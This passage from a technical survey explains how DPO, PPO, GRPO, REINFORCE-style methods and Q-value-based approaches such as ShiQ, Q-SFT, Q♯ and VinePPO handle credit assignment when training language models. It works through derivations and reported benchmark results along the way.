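with a value of zero once the text has ended. Here $r(s_t,a_t)$ can be any reward for a single token. It doesn't have to be zero before the end. Substituting the second equation into the first and solving for the reward gives

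$$r(s_t,a_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+V_\beta(s_t)-V_\beta(s_{t+1})$$

Now add this up over all the tokens of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel except the first:

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)=V_\beta(x)+\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The value of the prompt, $V_\beta(x)$, would be very hard to compute, since it involves every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two responses' total rewards, and both responses start from the same prompt, so this term cancels as well. What remains contains nothing except probabilities that the two language models can report. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and asking it to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible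 gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$-\log\sigma\big(g_\theta(y_w)-g_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

where $g_\theta(y)$ is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$.

"Direct Preference Optimization" (DPO) derived the same loss in 2023 by treating the whole response as one action. The token-level derivation therefore leaves the training code unchanged, but it affects what a developer may conclude about the trained model and suggests how to extend the method to conversations and other tasks with intermediate rewards.

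### Which rewards fit which Q-functions

Two results support reading logits as Q-values. The first is a lemma showing that, in text generation, reward functions and optimal soft Q-functions correspond one-to-one.

Every Q-function comes from some reward, given by $r(s,a)=Q_\beta(s,a)-V_\beta(s\cdot a)$, where the soft values $V_\beta$ are computed from $Q_\beta$. To show that this reward is unique, suppose two different rewards shared a Q-function. Working backwards from the ends of texts, we reach a first place where the rewards differ. Everything after that place is the same under both, so the value of the next prefix is also the same. The two Q-values must then differ by exactly as much as the rewards do, which contradicts the assumption. This argument relies on the process never returning to an earlier state, which holds here because the text always grows.

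The second result concerns rewards that no comparison of finished texts could tell apart. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each prefix, and define a new reward

$$r'(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

Reinforcement learning researchers call this potential-based reward shaping, and Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Suppose a three-token text earns rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and the potential is 0 at the prompt, 0.6 after the first token, 0.3 after the second and 0 at the end. The new rewards are 0.6, −0.3 and 0.7, which are distributed differently across the tokens but still add up to 1.

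The formula for $r(s_t,a_t)$ in the derivation has this same shape. Rearranged, it says that the log-ratio $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the original reward, shaped with the soft value as its potential. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that every reward consistent with the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent of the form

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$$

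for some policy $\pi$, where "equivalent" means that it implies the same optimal policy and the same preferences between responses to a prompt. The potential has to be zero at the end of every text, or shaping could favour one ending over another.

This theorem implies that DPO can skip the reward model without limiting the rewards it can learn. It also implies that the per-token log-ratios are only one of many ways to divide the same total among the tokens, so a developer who reads a token's log-ratio as *the* contribution of that token is adding an assumption.

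### How much the claim says

Softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits at a prefix. Logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 12 and 10. At $\beta=0.1$, the first pair corresponds to folded Q-values of 0.2 and 0, and the second to 1.2 and 1.0. Two models that differ only in this way write identical text, but the second pair implies that the prefix is worth 1.0 more. Raising every logit at one prefix also moves some reward from the token that led there to whichever token comes next. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge this free parameter and note that the sequence of values it produces may not be smooth.

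So a single model's logits can rank the tokens at one prefix, but they can't show whether one prefix is more promising than another, which is much of what people want from a value function. The trained model and its reference together do better. If the whole reward comes at the end of the text, each token's log-ratio is the change in soft value that it causes, so

$$V_\beta(s_t)=V_\beta(x)+\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_{<t}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{<t}\mid x)}$$

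where $y_{<t}$ is the text written so far. Values are then fixed up to one constant per prompt. (In the A/B example at $\beta=0.1$, the best policy writes B with probability 0.80 instead of 0.5, and $0.1\times\log(0.80/0.5)\approx0.047$ is indeed the rise in soft value from 0.792 to 0.839.) This is a stronger statement than the slogan about logits, and a more useful one, but it holds only for a policy that really is optimal for the reward in question.

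That condition makes the claim informative, because by the lemma every language model, even one with random weights, is soft-optimal for some reward. A model trained without human feedback is optimal, relative to itself, for a reward of zero everywhere. A model trained on web pages is optimal for a reward that is higher for text that resembles web pages, relative to a reference policy that picks tokens uniformly at random. We therefore can't conclude that a model's text is good just because its logits are a Q-function, unless something ties the reward to people's judgments.

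DPO ties the logits to the comparisons through a Bradley-Terry fit. The fit estimates a soft value of scores, in units of log-odds, not an acceptance probability. It also depends on the choices following the Bradley-Terry formula. Clavier and colleagues tested a case where they don't, with three options whose rewards were 2.5, 2 and 1, a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.5$. The best penalised policy picks the top option about 71% of the time. In their 10,000 simulated comparisons the better option always won, and DPO learned the wrong policy. When the better option always wins, the comparisons show which option is better but not by how much, so DPO cannot recover the 71%.

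The loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so the policy can widen that gap while making both responses less likely. The probability they lose goes to texts that no labeler compared, and the implied reward for those texts is only the network's extrapolation.

### Beam search and edited summaries

Rafailov and colleagues ran their experiments with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the Reddit summarisation dataset known as TL;DR. One set of experiments tested a prediction about search. Several groups had improved their models' output by training a separate value function and searching for continuations with a high predicted value. Suppose such a search looks $K$ tokens ahead, adding up the rewards and the reference log-probabilities and finishing with the soft value of the prefix that it reaches. By the same cancellation as before,

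$$\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\big[r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\big]+V_\beta(s_K)=V_\beta(s_0)+\beta\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\log\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Because the starting value is the same for every continuation, searching with the value function is equivalent to searching for the most probable text under the optimal policy. A DPO model can be used in place of that policy. Beam search approximates this search by extending a fixed number of partial texts, called beams, at each step and keeping the most probable results.

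Rafailov and colleagues trained DPO models at three values of $\beta$, generated summaries for 256 held-out prompts, and had GPT-4 compare each with the human-preferred summary in the dataset. Five beams raised win rates by 10 to 15% over a single beam, about as much as Mudgal and colleagues gained with a separately trained value function. With more than five beams, the summaries became much longer and win rates fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as over-optimisation, in which the search finds texts whose implied reward overstates their quality.

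The result fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence that the logits contain values, because picking more probable text can improve a model's output for other reasons. Running the same beam search on the reference model would be a useful control. The decline beyond five beams also counts against the claim that the logits contain accurate values, since a more thorough search over accurate Q-values should not give worse results.

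The other test was about credit assignment. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post whose author had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 for an entry-level job and been offered $38,000. They changed the offer to $250,000 and the job to a management position, then coloured each token by its log-ratio. The wrong salary and job title stood out with low values, and the other tokens hardly changed. In two further posts, an invented "busted knee" and an invented "iPhone" also stood out by their log-ratios.

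Part of this result was guaranteed. The two versions are identical up to the first error, so their log-ratios are too, and any preference the model has for the correct version must show up at the error or after it. The theory didn't guarantee that the penalty would fall so neatly on the wrong words and leave the words after them almost untouched. Three hand-edited examples can't show how often that happens, or whether it happens with a fault that no single word contains, such as a weak argument. Rafailov and colleagues call the evidence qualitative and ask for larger studies.

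They also offer an explanation for a known oddity of DPO, that the preferred responses often become *less* likely during training. Averaged over the reference policy's own choices, the log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

which is zero before training and negative as soon as the policy moves. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses first, so those responses are typical of it, and their average log-ratio has to fall. When Rafailov and colleagues skipped that fine-tuning, the log-ratios of preferred responses stayed above zero. The explanation is convincing, but the identity holds for any two probability distributions, including distributions over whole responses, so it lends no particular support to the token-level view.

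### Training logits to be Q-values

DPO never uses a Q-value as a training target. A more direct approach is to train the logits to satisfy the Bellman equation, using the error in that equation as the loss. Clavier and colleagues tried this and found that the logits of an ordinary pretrained model are a bad starting point.

Their argument uses the case where the reward is zero everywhere. The reference policy is then already optimal, and a sensible method should leave it alone. But if the reference model's logits serve as folded Q-values, they violate the Bellman equation by

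$$\beta\big(v_{\text{ref}}(s_{t+1})-v_{\text{ref}}(s_t)\big),\qquad v_{\text{ref}}(s)=\log\sum_a e^{\ell_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

at every token before the last. The quantity $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the free shift again. Pretraining had no reason to keep it steady from one prefix to the next, so the first thing the loss does is correct a number with no effect on the text, at the risk of disturbing the policy on the way. This is a direct test of the slogan: pretrained logits, taken at face value, aren't the Q-values of the reward that a developer has in mind.

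The remedy in ShiQ (short for "shifted Q") is reward shaping with $-v_{\text{ref}}$ as the potential. The Bellman equation becomes

$$\beta\big(\ell(s_t,a_t)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(s_t,a_t)\big)=r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\big(v_\ell(s_{t+1})-v_{\text{ref}}(s_{t+1})\big)$$

where $v_\ell$ is the same log-sum for the model in training. At the solution, the left-hand side is exactly $Q_\beta(s_t,a_t)$, with no free constant. So in a model that this method has trained perfectly, the Q-value of a token is $\beta$ times the *change* in its logit since the reference model. With zero reward, the reference logits satisfy the equation from the start.

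A second problem is that learning is slow when the reward comes only at the end. A loss that links each token to the next carries information back one token per update, so in the simplest setting a 300-token answer needs 300 updates before the reward affects its first token. ShiQ instead adds up the equations from each token to the end of the text, so the final reward affects every prefix in a single update.

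Clavier and colleagues compared ShiQ with DPO and two other methods that treat the response as a whole, contrastive policy gradient (CoPG) and direct reward optimization (DRO). They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model on existing datasets of responses with reward labels, then used a reward model to score its answers to 128 held-out prompts. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, ShiQ did about as well as CoPG, and both reached higher rewards than DPO and DRO. ShiQ needs only one scored response per prompt, while CoPG needs two. On UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, DPO reached similar rewards but moved much further from the reference policy.

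In ShiQ's ablations, removing the correction for $v_{\text{ref}}$ made results worse, and the version that linked only neighbouring tokens failed to spread the reward. But a version that kept only the equation for the complete response, and dropped the ones for later prefixes, did as well as full ShiQ on single answers. With one reward at the end of one answer, requiring the logits to be consistent Q-values at every token brought no measurable benefit.

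The benefit appeared in tasks with intermediate rewards. In a five-by-five grid world with a reward of 4 at an intermediate square and 3 at the goal, only ShiQ reliably found both. On BFCL-V3, where a model calls software functions over several turns, ShiQ beat the multi-turn versions of DPO and CoPG, although the test set had only 40 examples. These rewards come from a program's checks, and a labeler's verdict on a finished answer doesn't provide intermediate rewards.

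Brown and colleagues deal with the missing shift differently, by learning it. Their algorithm, KL-regularised Q-learning, defines the Q-value as

$$Q_\theta(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+V_\theta(s)$$

where $V_\theta$ is an extra output that they add to the language model. The policy has no objective of its own. The model writes responses, the algorithm estimates the return from each token onward, and training pulls $Q_\theta$ towards those estimates. As the policy is part of the formula for $Q_\theta$, it changes too.

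Brown and colleagues prove that these updates match those of a modified PPO that penalises the policy for moving away from its previous version, instead of clipping the change as PPO usually does. At least here, adjusting a policy and learning a Q-function are two descriptions of the same procedure. Logits alone still seem not to be enough in practice, because the method needs a value output, as PPO does.

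In experiments by Brown and colleagues, Q-learning only matched ordinary PPO on the RLHF objective, but GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred the Q-learning responses at every penalty strength they tried. With only 32 prompts per dataset, each judged in both orders, even the 80% intervals are wide, so the results only hint at an advantage.

### Q-values stored elsewhere

*Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) stores Q-values in a language model's probabilities rather than its logits. It modifies ordinary fine-tuning by weighting the usual loss on each token in the data by an estimate of that token's Q-value, and spreading the leftover weight evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. With total rewards between 0 and 1, a token's probability ends up near its original probability multiplied by its Q-value. This product is the numerator of Bayes' rule for conditioning on acceptance. To estimate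 the Q-value at the next step, the method divides the learned probability by the original one.

Hong and colleagues prove that, apart from tokens with negligible Q-values, the learned probability $p(a\mid s)$ satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a)\;\ge\;p(a\mid s)\;\ge\;Q^*(s,a)\,\pi_{\text{data}}(a\mid s)$$

where $Q^*$ is the optimal Q-value and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the policy that produced the data. The bounds are loose for rare tokens. If a token has a Q-value of 0.9 and appeared 1% of the time, its learned probability can be anywhere from 0.009 to 0.9. Some looseness is unavoidable, because probabilities add up to 1 and Q-values don't. Two continuations can both succeed 90% of the time, but they can't both have a probability of 0.9. Clavier and colleagues add that the theory doesn't guarantee the best policy even under ideal conditions.

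The method still did well when Hong and colleagues tested it on tasks with many turns, mostly using GPT2-medium (345 million parameters). They compared it with plain fine-tuning and with implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which trains new value outputs from scratch. In Twenty Questions, where each wrong question loses a point, it averaged −13.1, against −14.2 for ILQL and −17.3 for fine-tuning. In the word game Wordle it scored −2.11, about level with ILQL's −2.08 and well ahead of fine-tuning's −3.81. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it scored 0.63, against 0.55 for fine-tuning and 0.60 for prompting the much larger GPT-3.5.

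The method's lead over ILQL on Twenty Questions grew with a tenth of the data and larger versions of GPT-2. This supports the practical idea behind the logits view, that a pretrained model's outputs contain knowledge worth keeping when it learns values. The rewards came from games, shopping tasks and simulated households, so the results don't show that the method recovers values from human judgments.

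Zhou and colleagues' Q♯ takes the opposite approach and leaves the language model unchanged. A separate, smaller network learns how the reference policy's rewards are distributed after each token, and Q♯ computes soft Q-values from its predictions. In each round, the model steered by these values writes the first part of a text, the reference policy finishes it, and the result becomes training data. The learning target stays fixed because it depends only on the reference policy, whereas PPO's value function has to track a policy that keeps changing.

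In experiments on the star-graph task, using a separate network made a large difference. Several paths lead out from a central node, and the model has to write the path that ends at a given goal. A model trained on next-token prediction learns the shortcut of picking a first node at random and following that path to its end, which succeeds one time in five when there are five paths. Q♯ and controlled decoding both came close to perfect accuracy. REINFORCE, a basic policy-training method, did no better than the shortcut, and DPO's accuracy fell to zero because it lowered the probability of preferred and rejected paths alike.

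Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO *can* represent any reward of the relevant kind, but its failure on the star graph shows that it doesn't always learn the right one. REINFORCE had the same trouble. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is hard for a network to unlearn. If so, a pretrained model's logits can be a poor way to represent Q-values, because they start with the errors from pretraining, which may be hard to correct.

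The gains were smaller on mathematics problems. A one-billion-parameter value network raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on the MATH benchmark from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a three-billion-parameter one raised it to 64.1%. The older Llama 3 70B gained about one point, and its accuracy under majority voting fell slightly. Zhou and colleagues also compared two designs for the value network. One took a prefix and output a value for every token in the vocabulary, in the same arrangement as a language model's logits. The other took the prefix with one candidate token attached and output a single value. The second did about one percentage point better on both validation sets, perhaps because it uses more computation per candidate.

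### Learning only the correction

If the useful Q-value is the change in a logit, a developer can freeze the model and learn only the change. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta et al., 2026) starts from the same penalised objective and shows that the best amount to add to a token's logit is $Q_\beta(s,a)/\beta$, up to a constant at each prefix. For problems with checkable answers, the paper uses a reward of 0 for a correct answer and minus infinity for a wrong one. The correction is then the log of the probability that the base model answers correctly after writing that token, as in conditioning on acceptance.

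The full correction differs from prefix to prefix. Cohen and colleagues ask how much of it a single vector can capture if the same vector, with one number per token in the vocabulary, is added at every prefix. Many commercial interfaces allow users to add such a vector, so the method works on models whose weights are secret. To estimate the vector, the researchers sample solutions from the base model, pick random positions, and average the successes that followed each token, giving extra weight to tokens the model rarely writes.

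With Llama 3.1 8B, the learned fixed vector raised accuracy on 5,000 MATH problems from 30.3% to 33.1%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but with 45 test questions the difference is three correct answers. A version that grouped tokens into 32 clusters scored close to the base model. The fixed vector favoured digits, mathematical delimiters and the marker that ends an answer, and it discouraged restating the question or starting a tutorial.

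One vector can capture those habits because they help or hurt in much the same way wherever they occur. But most of what makes a token good or bad depends on what came before it. Whether "Canberra" is the right word, for example, depends on the question. Fine-tuning the same model with reinforcement learning, which can take the prefix into account, gave better results than the fixed vector. The gap was especially large when the aim was shorter answers. The vector cut the average MATH solution from 941 tokens to 864, while fine-tuning cut it to 466.

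## The view that a whole response is one action

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that RLHF doesn't need the logits view's value for every token. People judge only complete responses, and because transitions are deterministic, the environment adds no new information between the first token and the last. The paper therefore treats RLHF as a bandit problem, with the whole response as the action.

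On this view, values for prefixes are an optional way to make training less noisy, and RLHF has little noise to remove. Researchers developed PPO for robots and games, where the policy starts out random and one bad update can ruin it. RLHF instead starts from a fine-tuned language model that puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. In Ahmadian and colleagues' runs, PPO's clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm.

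### The same gradient, estimated two ways

Training raises the expected reward by moving the policy's parameters along its gradient. REINFORCE, a method from 1992, estimates that gradient from complete texts:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(R(x,y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $R(x,y)$ is the score minus the KL penalty, and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. If $R(x,y)$ is above $b$, the update makes the text $y$ more likely, and every token in it gets the same weight.

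To compare this with token-level training, split $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ into its sum over tokens and look at one position. Among all the texts that share the prefix $s_t$ and the next token $a_t$, the factor $\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the same. Only their average reward matters, and that average is the Q-value:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big]$$

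(Penalties on earlier tokens depend only on the prefix, so they act as part of the baseline.) A baseline changes nothing on average, because at any prefix

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)=\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=\nabla 1=0$$

We can therefore subtract the value $V^{\pi}(s_t)$ at each position, which gives

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

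So a developer who never computes a Q-value still follows, on average, the gradient that exact Q-values would give.

The estimates differ in how noisy they are. In the earlier prompt, the policy starts with A or B equally often, and their Q-values are 0.7 and 0.4. The true gradient for A's logit is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.075. With raw verdicts, one text gives an estimate of 0.5 if it starts with A and is accepted, −0.5 if it starts with B and is accepted, and 0 if it is rejected. Reducing the standard error to a third of the true gradient takes about 210 texts. Subtracting a baseline of 0.55 reduces that to 90. With exact advantages, every text gives 0.075, so one is enough.

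That comparison favors the token-level method because it assumes exact advantages, which nobody has. Suppose a value network wrongly predicts 0.8 after B, and training relies on that prediction instead of the final verdict, as generalized advantage estimation does at $\lambda=0$. The estimated gradient is then 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.8) = −0.025, which has the wrong sign, and sampling more texts won't correct it until the network improves. At $\lambda=1$, the network's errors only add noise to the estimate.

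### REINFORCE against PPO

Ahmadian and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues (HH), using Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B. Besides REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline, they tried REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). RLOO samples $k$ responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others:

$$R(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(x,y_j)$$

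They also ran a "vanilla policy gradient", which treats each token as an action and uses a learned value for each prefix, but only as a baseline. GPT-4 compared the outputs with the original completions in the datasets, giving these win rates in per cent:

| Method | Action | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLOO, k = 4 | Response | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | Response | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
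| REINFORCE with baseline | Response | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The most informative comparison is between REINFORCE and the vanilla policy gradient, because both are unbiased and differ mainly in the baseline. The vanilla policy gradient's learned value for every prefix did no better than REINFORCE's single running average. PPO's reward also fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased from 1 to 0, which suggests that relying on the value network's predictions hurt more than the reduction in noise helped.

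PPO's 32.0% is weaker evidence. Its answers on HH averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four samples, so that run probably went wrong in a way that better tuning might have fixed. Ahmadian and colleagues also acknowledge in the preprint that they didn't check the simulated judgments against human ones.

### Replacing the value model with a group

The method that made value-free training common was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to save computing resources. The value model is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and GRPO drops it. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and gives every token in response $i$ the same advantage,

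$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The numerator is RLOO's comparison multiplied by $(G-1)/G$ for a group of size $G$, so up to that point GRPO and RLOO are the same method.

Dividing by $\sigma_r$ changes how much each prompt counts. If four of eight responses are correct, the correct ones get +1 and the others −1. If only one is correct, it gets about +2.6 and the others −0.4. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the prompt. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. Lambert notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods, because the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with its group. GRPO therefore avoids storing a second network but often requires generating more text.

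### How well value models predict

Dropping the value model did little harm, even though a good one should have cut the noise considerably. The equality of the gradients doesn't explain this. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found in *VinePPO* that the value models in use were poor.

They trained DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH problems with PPO, then estimated the true value after each reasoning step by sampling 256 continuations and counting how many reached the right answer. The value network's predictions came within 0.05 of these estimates at most 65% of the time. They also sampled five possible next steps and used the network to pick the one with the highest value, which it did little better than chance for most of training. Its predictions were worse towards the end of a solution, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data and later ones are more varied.

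Yet explained variance, a standard measure of fit, was between 0.7 and 0.9 across their tasks. A network can score well on it by learning which problems are easy, but credit assignment requires knowing how the chance of success changes within one solution.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, traced this pattern to the training signal. With one reward at the end, the value network has to predict the same outcome $R$ at every position of a response. For predictions $v_1,\dots,v_T$ with mean $\bar v$,

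$$\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-\bar v)^2$$

and the last term penalises any variation within the response. Neighbouring prefixes also differ by only one token, so training on all of them repeats nearly the same update. Li and colleagues trained the value network on just three well-separated positions per response. Its error fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, and the resulting policies improved too. The penalty doesn't make the target wrong, since with unlimited data and a flexible enough network the true values still minimise the loss. It makes them hard to learn from one outcome per response.

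Kazemnejad and colleagues' remedy was to measure values instead of predicting them. At each reasoning step, VinePPO samples nine continuations from the current policy and uses their average reward as the value. The rest of PPO is unchanged, so comparing the two methods isolates the quality of the values. VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both MATH and GSM8K. With the 1.1-billion-parameter RhoMath, each iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's, but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the total time. With the larger DeepSeekMath, iterations took twice as long, and VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in two thirds of the total time.

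VinePPO is the best evidence against calling prefix values unnecessary. It shows that accurate values can help, at least for mathematics, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues showed that *learned* values added nothing in their set-up. The gain may depend on how few steps matter. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely changed the chance of success, so a method that weights every token equally directs most of its training signal at tokens that made little difference.

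### Repairing the value model for long answers

Ordinary PPO fails badly at training reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before answering. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to two problems in how developers train the value model.

One is the habit of starting the value model as a copy of the reward model, which comes from the early OpenAI papers. Such a model gives unfinished text lower scores, so predicted values rise along every response, a drift that the martingale check would reveal. Each step looks like an improvement, and the errors add up, giving the earliest tokens the largest advantages. In their experiments, answers became much shorter and accuracy fell.

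The other cause is $\lambda$. At the common setting of 0.95, the final reward loses more than 99% of its weight over the 100 tokens before the end, so the value model hardly learns from it at the start of a long answer.

Their method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), first trains the value model on responses from a fixed policy. It then uses $\lambda=1$ to train the value model and a lower $\lambda$ to train the policy. With Qwen2.5 32B on problems from the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, ordinary PPO scored 5.6%, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. When longer answers were allowed, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%, though the two scored about the same on science questions and programming.

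Their test of the policy's $\lambda$ contradicts the earlier RLHF result from Ahmadian and colleagues, who used short answers. VC-PPO scored 29.4% at $\lambda=1$, 41.9% at 0.99, 41.3% at 0.95 and 34.3% at 0.9. So with long answers and a calibrated value model, accepting a little bias to reduce noise improved the score considerably. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) added seven changes to PPO and again reported better AIME results than GRPO and DAPO, neither of which uses a value model.

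Later comparisons found a smaller gap. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), GRPO averaged 49.96% and VC-PPO 50.85% over three runs on six mathematics benchmarks. VC-PPO's worst run was slightly better than GRPO's best, so the lead may be real, but it is less than one percentage point.

### Token-level credit without a value model

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but the tokens' probabilities don't all move in the same direction. In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured each token's probability before and after a training step. They found that the probabilities of nearly half the tokens moved in the opposite direction to their response's advantage, and that the proportions that rose and fell were about the same in correct and incorrect responses.

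The reason is that all tokens share the same parameters. For small steps, the change in the log-probability of token $j$ is approximately

$$\eta\;\operatorname*{mean}_{k}\big[(g_k\cdot g_j)\,A_k\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, the mean runs over every token $k$ in the batch, $A_k$ is the advantage of the response containing token $k$, and $g_k$ is the gradient of that token's log-probability. Token $j$ therefore responds to every token whose gradient overlaps with its own. Looking only at the network's last layer, Cheng and colleagues found that the overlap is large mainly when both positions contain the same token and the model was unsure of it each time. Two occurrences with probability 0.5 have an overlap factor of 0.25, while two with probability 0.99 have 0.0001.

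One proposal is that credit assignment happens through cancellation. When a phrase appears in both correct and incorrect responses, the correct ones raise its probability and the incorrect ones lower it, so the changes roughly cancel. A token found mainly in correct responses becomes more likely overall.

To test this, they estimated individual tokens' advantages directly, by sampling continuations from a prefix with and without the token and taking the difference in success rates. Tokens that GRPO had made more likely had higher advantages than those it had made less likely, in both correct and incorrect responses. The gap grew with more samples, but disappeared or reversed when nearly all responses to a prompt were right or nearly all were wrong.

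The policy gradient formula already predicts part of this result. Averaged over enough texts, the reward estimates each token's Q-value, so tokens with positive advantages should tend to become more likely. The hypothesis also proposes how one batch can achieve this when few of its responses share a prefix beyond the opening words. The average gap in success probability was only a few thousandths, so the credit is weak. Separating correct and incorrect responses into different updates hurt training, as the hypothesis predicts. Keeping each prompt's responses together and balancing right and wrong answers raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 37.8% to 45.0%, but raised Qwen3-4B's only from 49.1% to 50.8%.

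The group baseline can't be the whole explanation, because PPO and plain REINFORCE also work surprisingly well on language models, as *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) points out. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, proves a more general result that needs only one response per prompt. Suppose a developer wants to fit the policy to the advantages of the model that wrote the texts, under a KL penalty. Let $\mathcal L_Q$ be the loss that uses true Q-values and $\mathcal L_R$ the same loss with the final reward in their place. Then

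$$\mathcal L_R=\mathcal L_Q+\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t\big(R-Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\big)^2$$

The extra term doesn't depend on the policy being trained, so both losses have the same gradient. Replacing the Q-value with the verdict adds noise but no bias, as long as the calculation subtracts the average token gradient under the model that wrote the text. This result is theoretical, and Zhang leaves large-scale experiments to future work.

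Zhang also shows that the choice between tokens and responses can matter. The token-level and response-level gradients are equal at the starting policy, but the two penalised updates have different target policies. In the A/B example at $\beta=0.1$, the response-level target raises B from 50% to 80% because it accounts for the new policy following B with the excellent text. The token-level target multiplies each token's probability by $e^{A^{\pi}(s,a)/\beta}$, with advantages calculated as if the old policy will write the rest, so it raises A to 95%. Repeating the token-level step from each new policy corrects this, with B returning to about 50% after the second step and reaching 95% after the third. Using soft values instead of ordinary advantages removes the discrepancy immediately, consistent with Brown and colleagues' result that the penalised problem is the same at both levels.

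### What would separate the two views

Since both methods estimate the same gradient, a single win for PPO or GRPO settles little. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, show why results have conflicted. They measure how closely an estimated gradient points in the true direction, using the cosine of the angle between them. For a batch of $B$ responses, this is roughly

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

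where $\nu$ measures the noise and $c$ is the best alignment that any batch size can reach. Suppose, for illustration, that PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=100$, while GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=1000$. With 100 responses, PPO's alignment is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.30. With 10,000, PPO has 0.80 and GRPO 0.95. They cross at 1,500.

Results from more than 1,200 training runs broadly fit this picture. With Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, PPO generally did better than GRPO at small batch sizes. At about 1,000 responses per batch, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its value model and matched the versions that relied on it less. On long tasks in a computer terminal, GRPO matched PPO at about 2,000 responses per batch, though each setting had only one training run. In a simulated running task with 200 steps, most versions of PPO still did better than GRPO at the largest batch size, 65,536. The value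 models in these experiments also had access to information hidden from the policy, such as the reference answer in mathematics, so PPO had help that wouldn't be available for open-ended requests.

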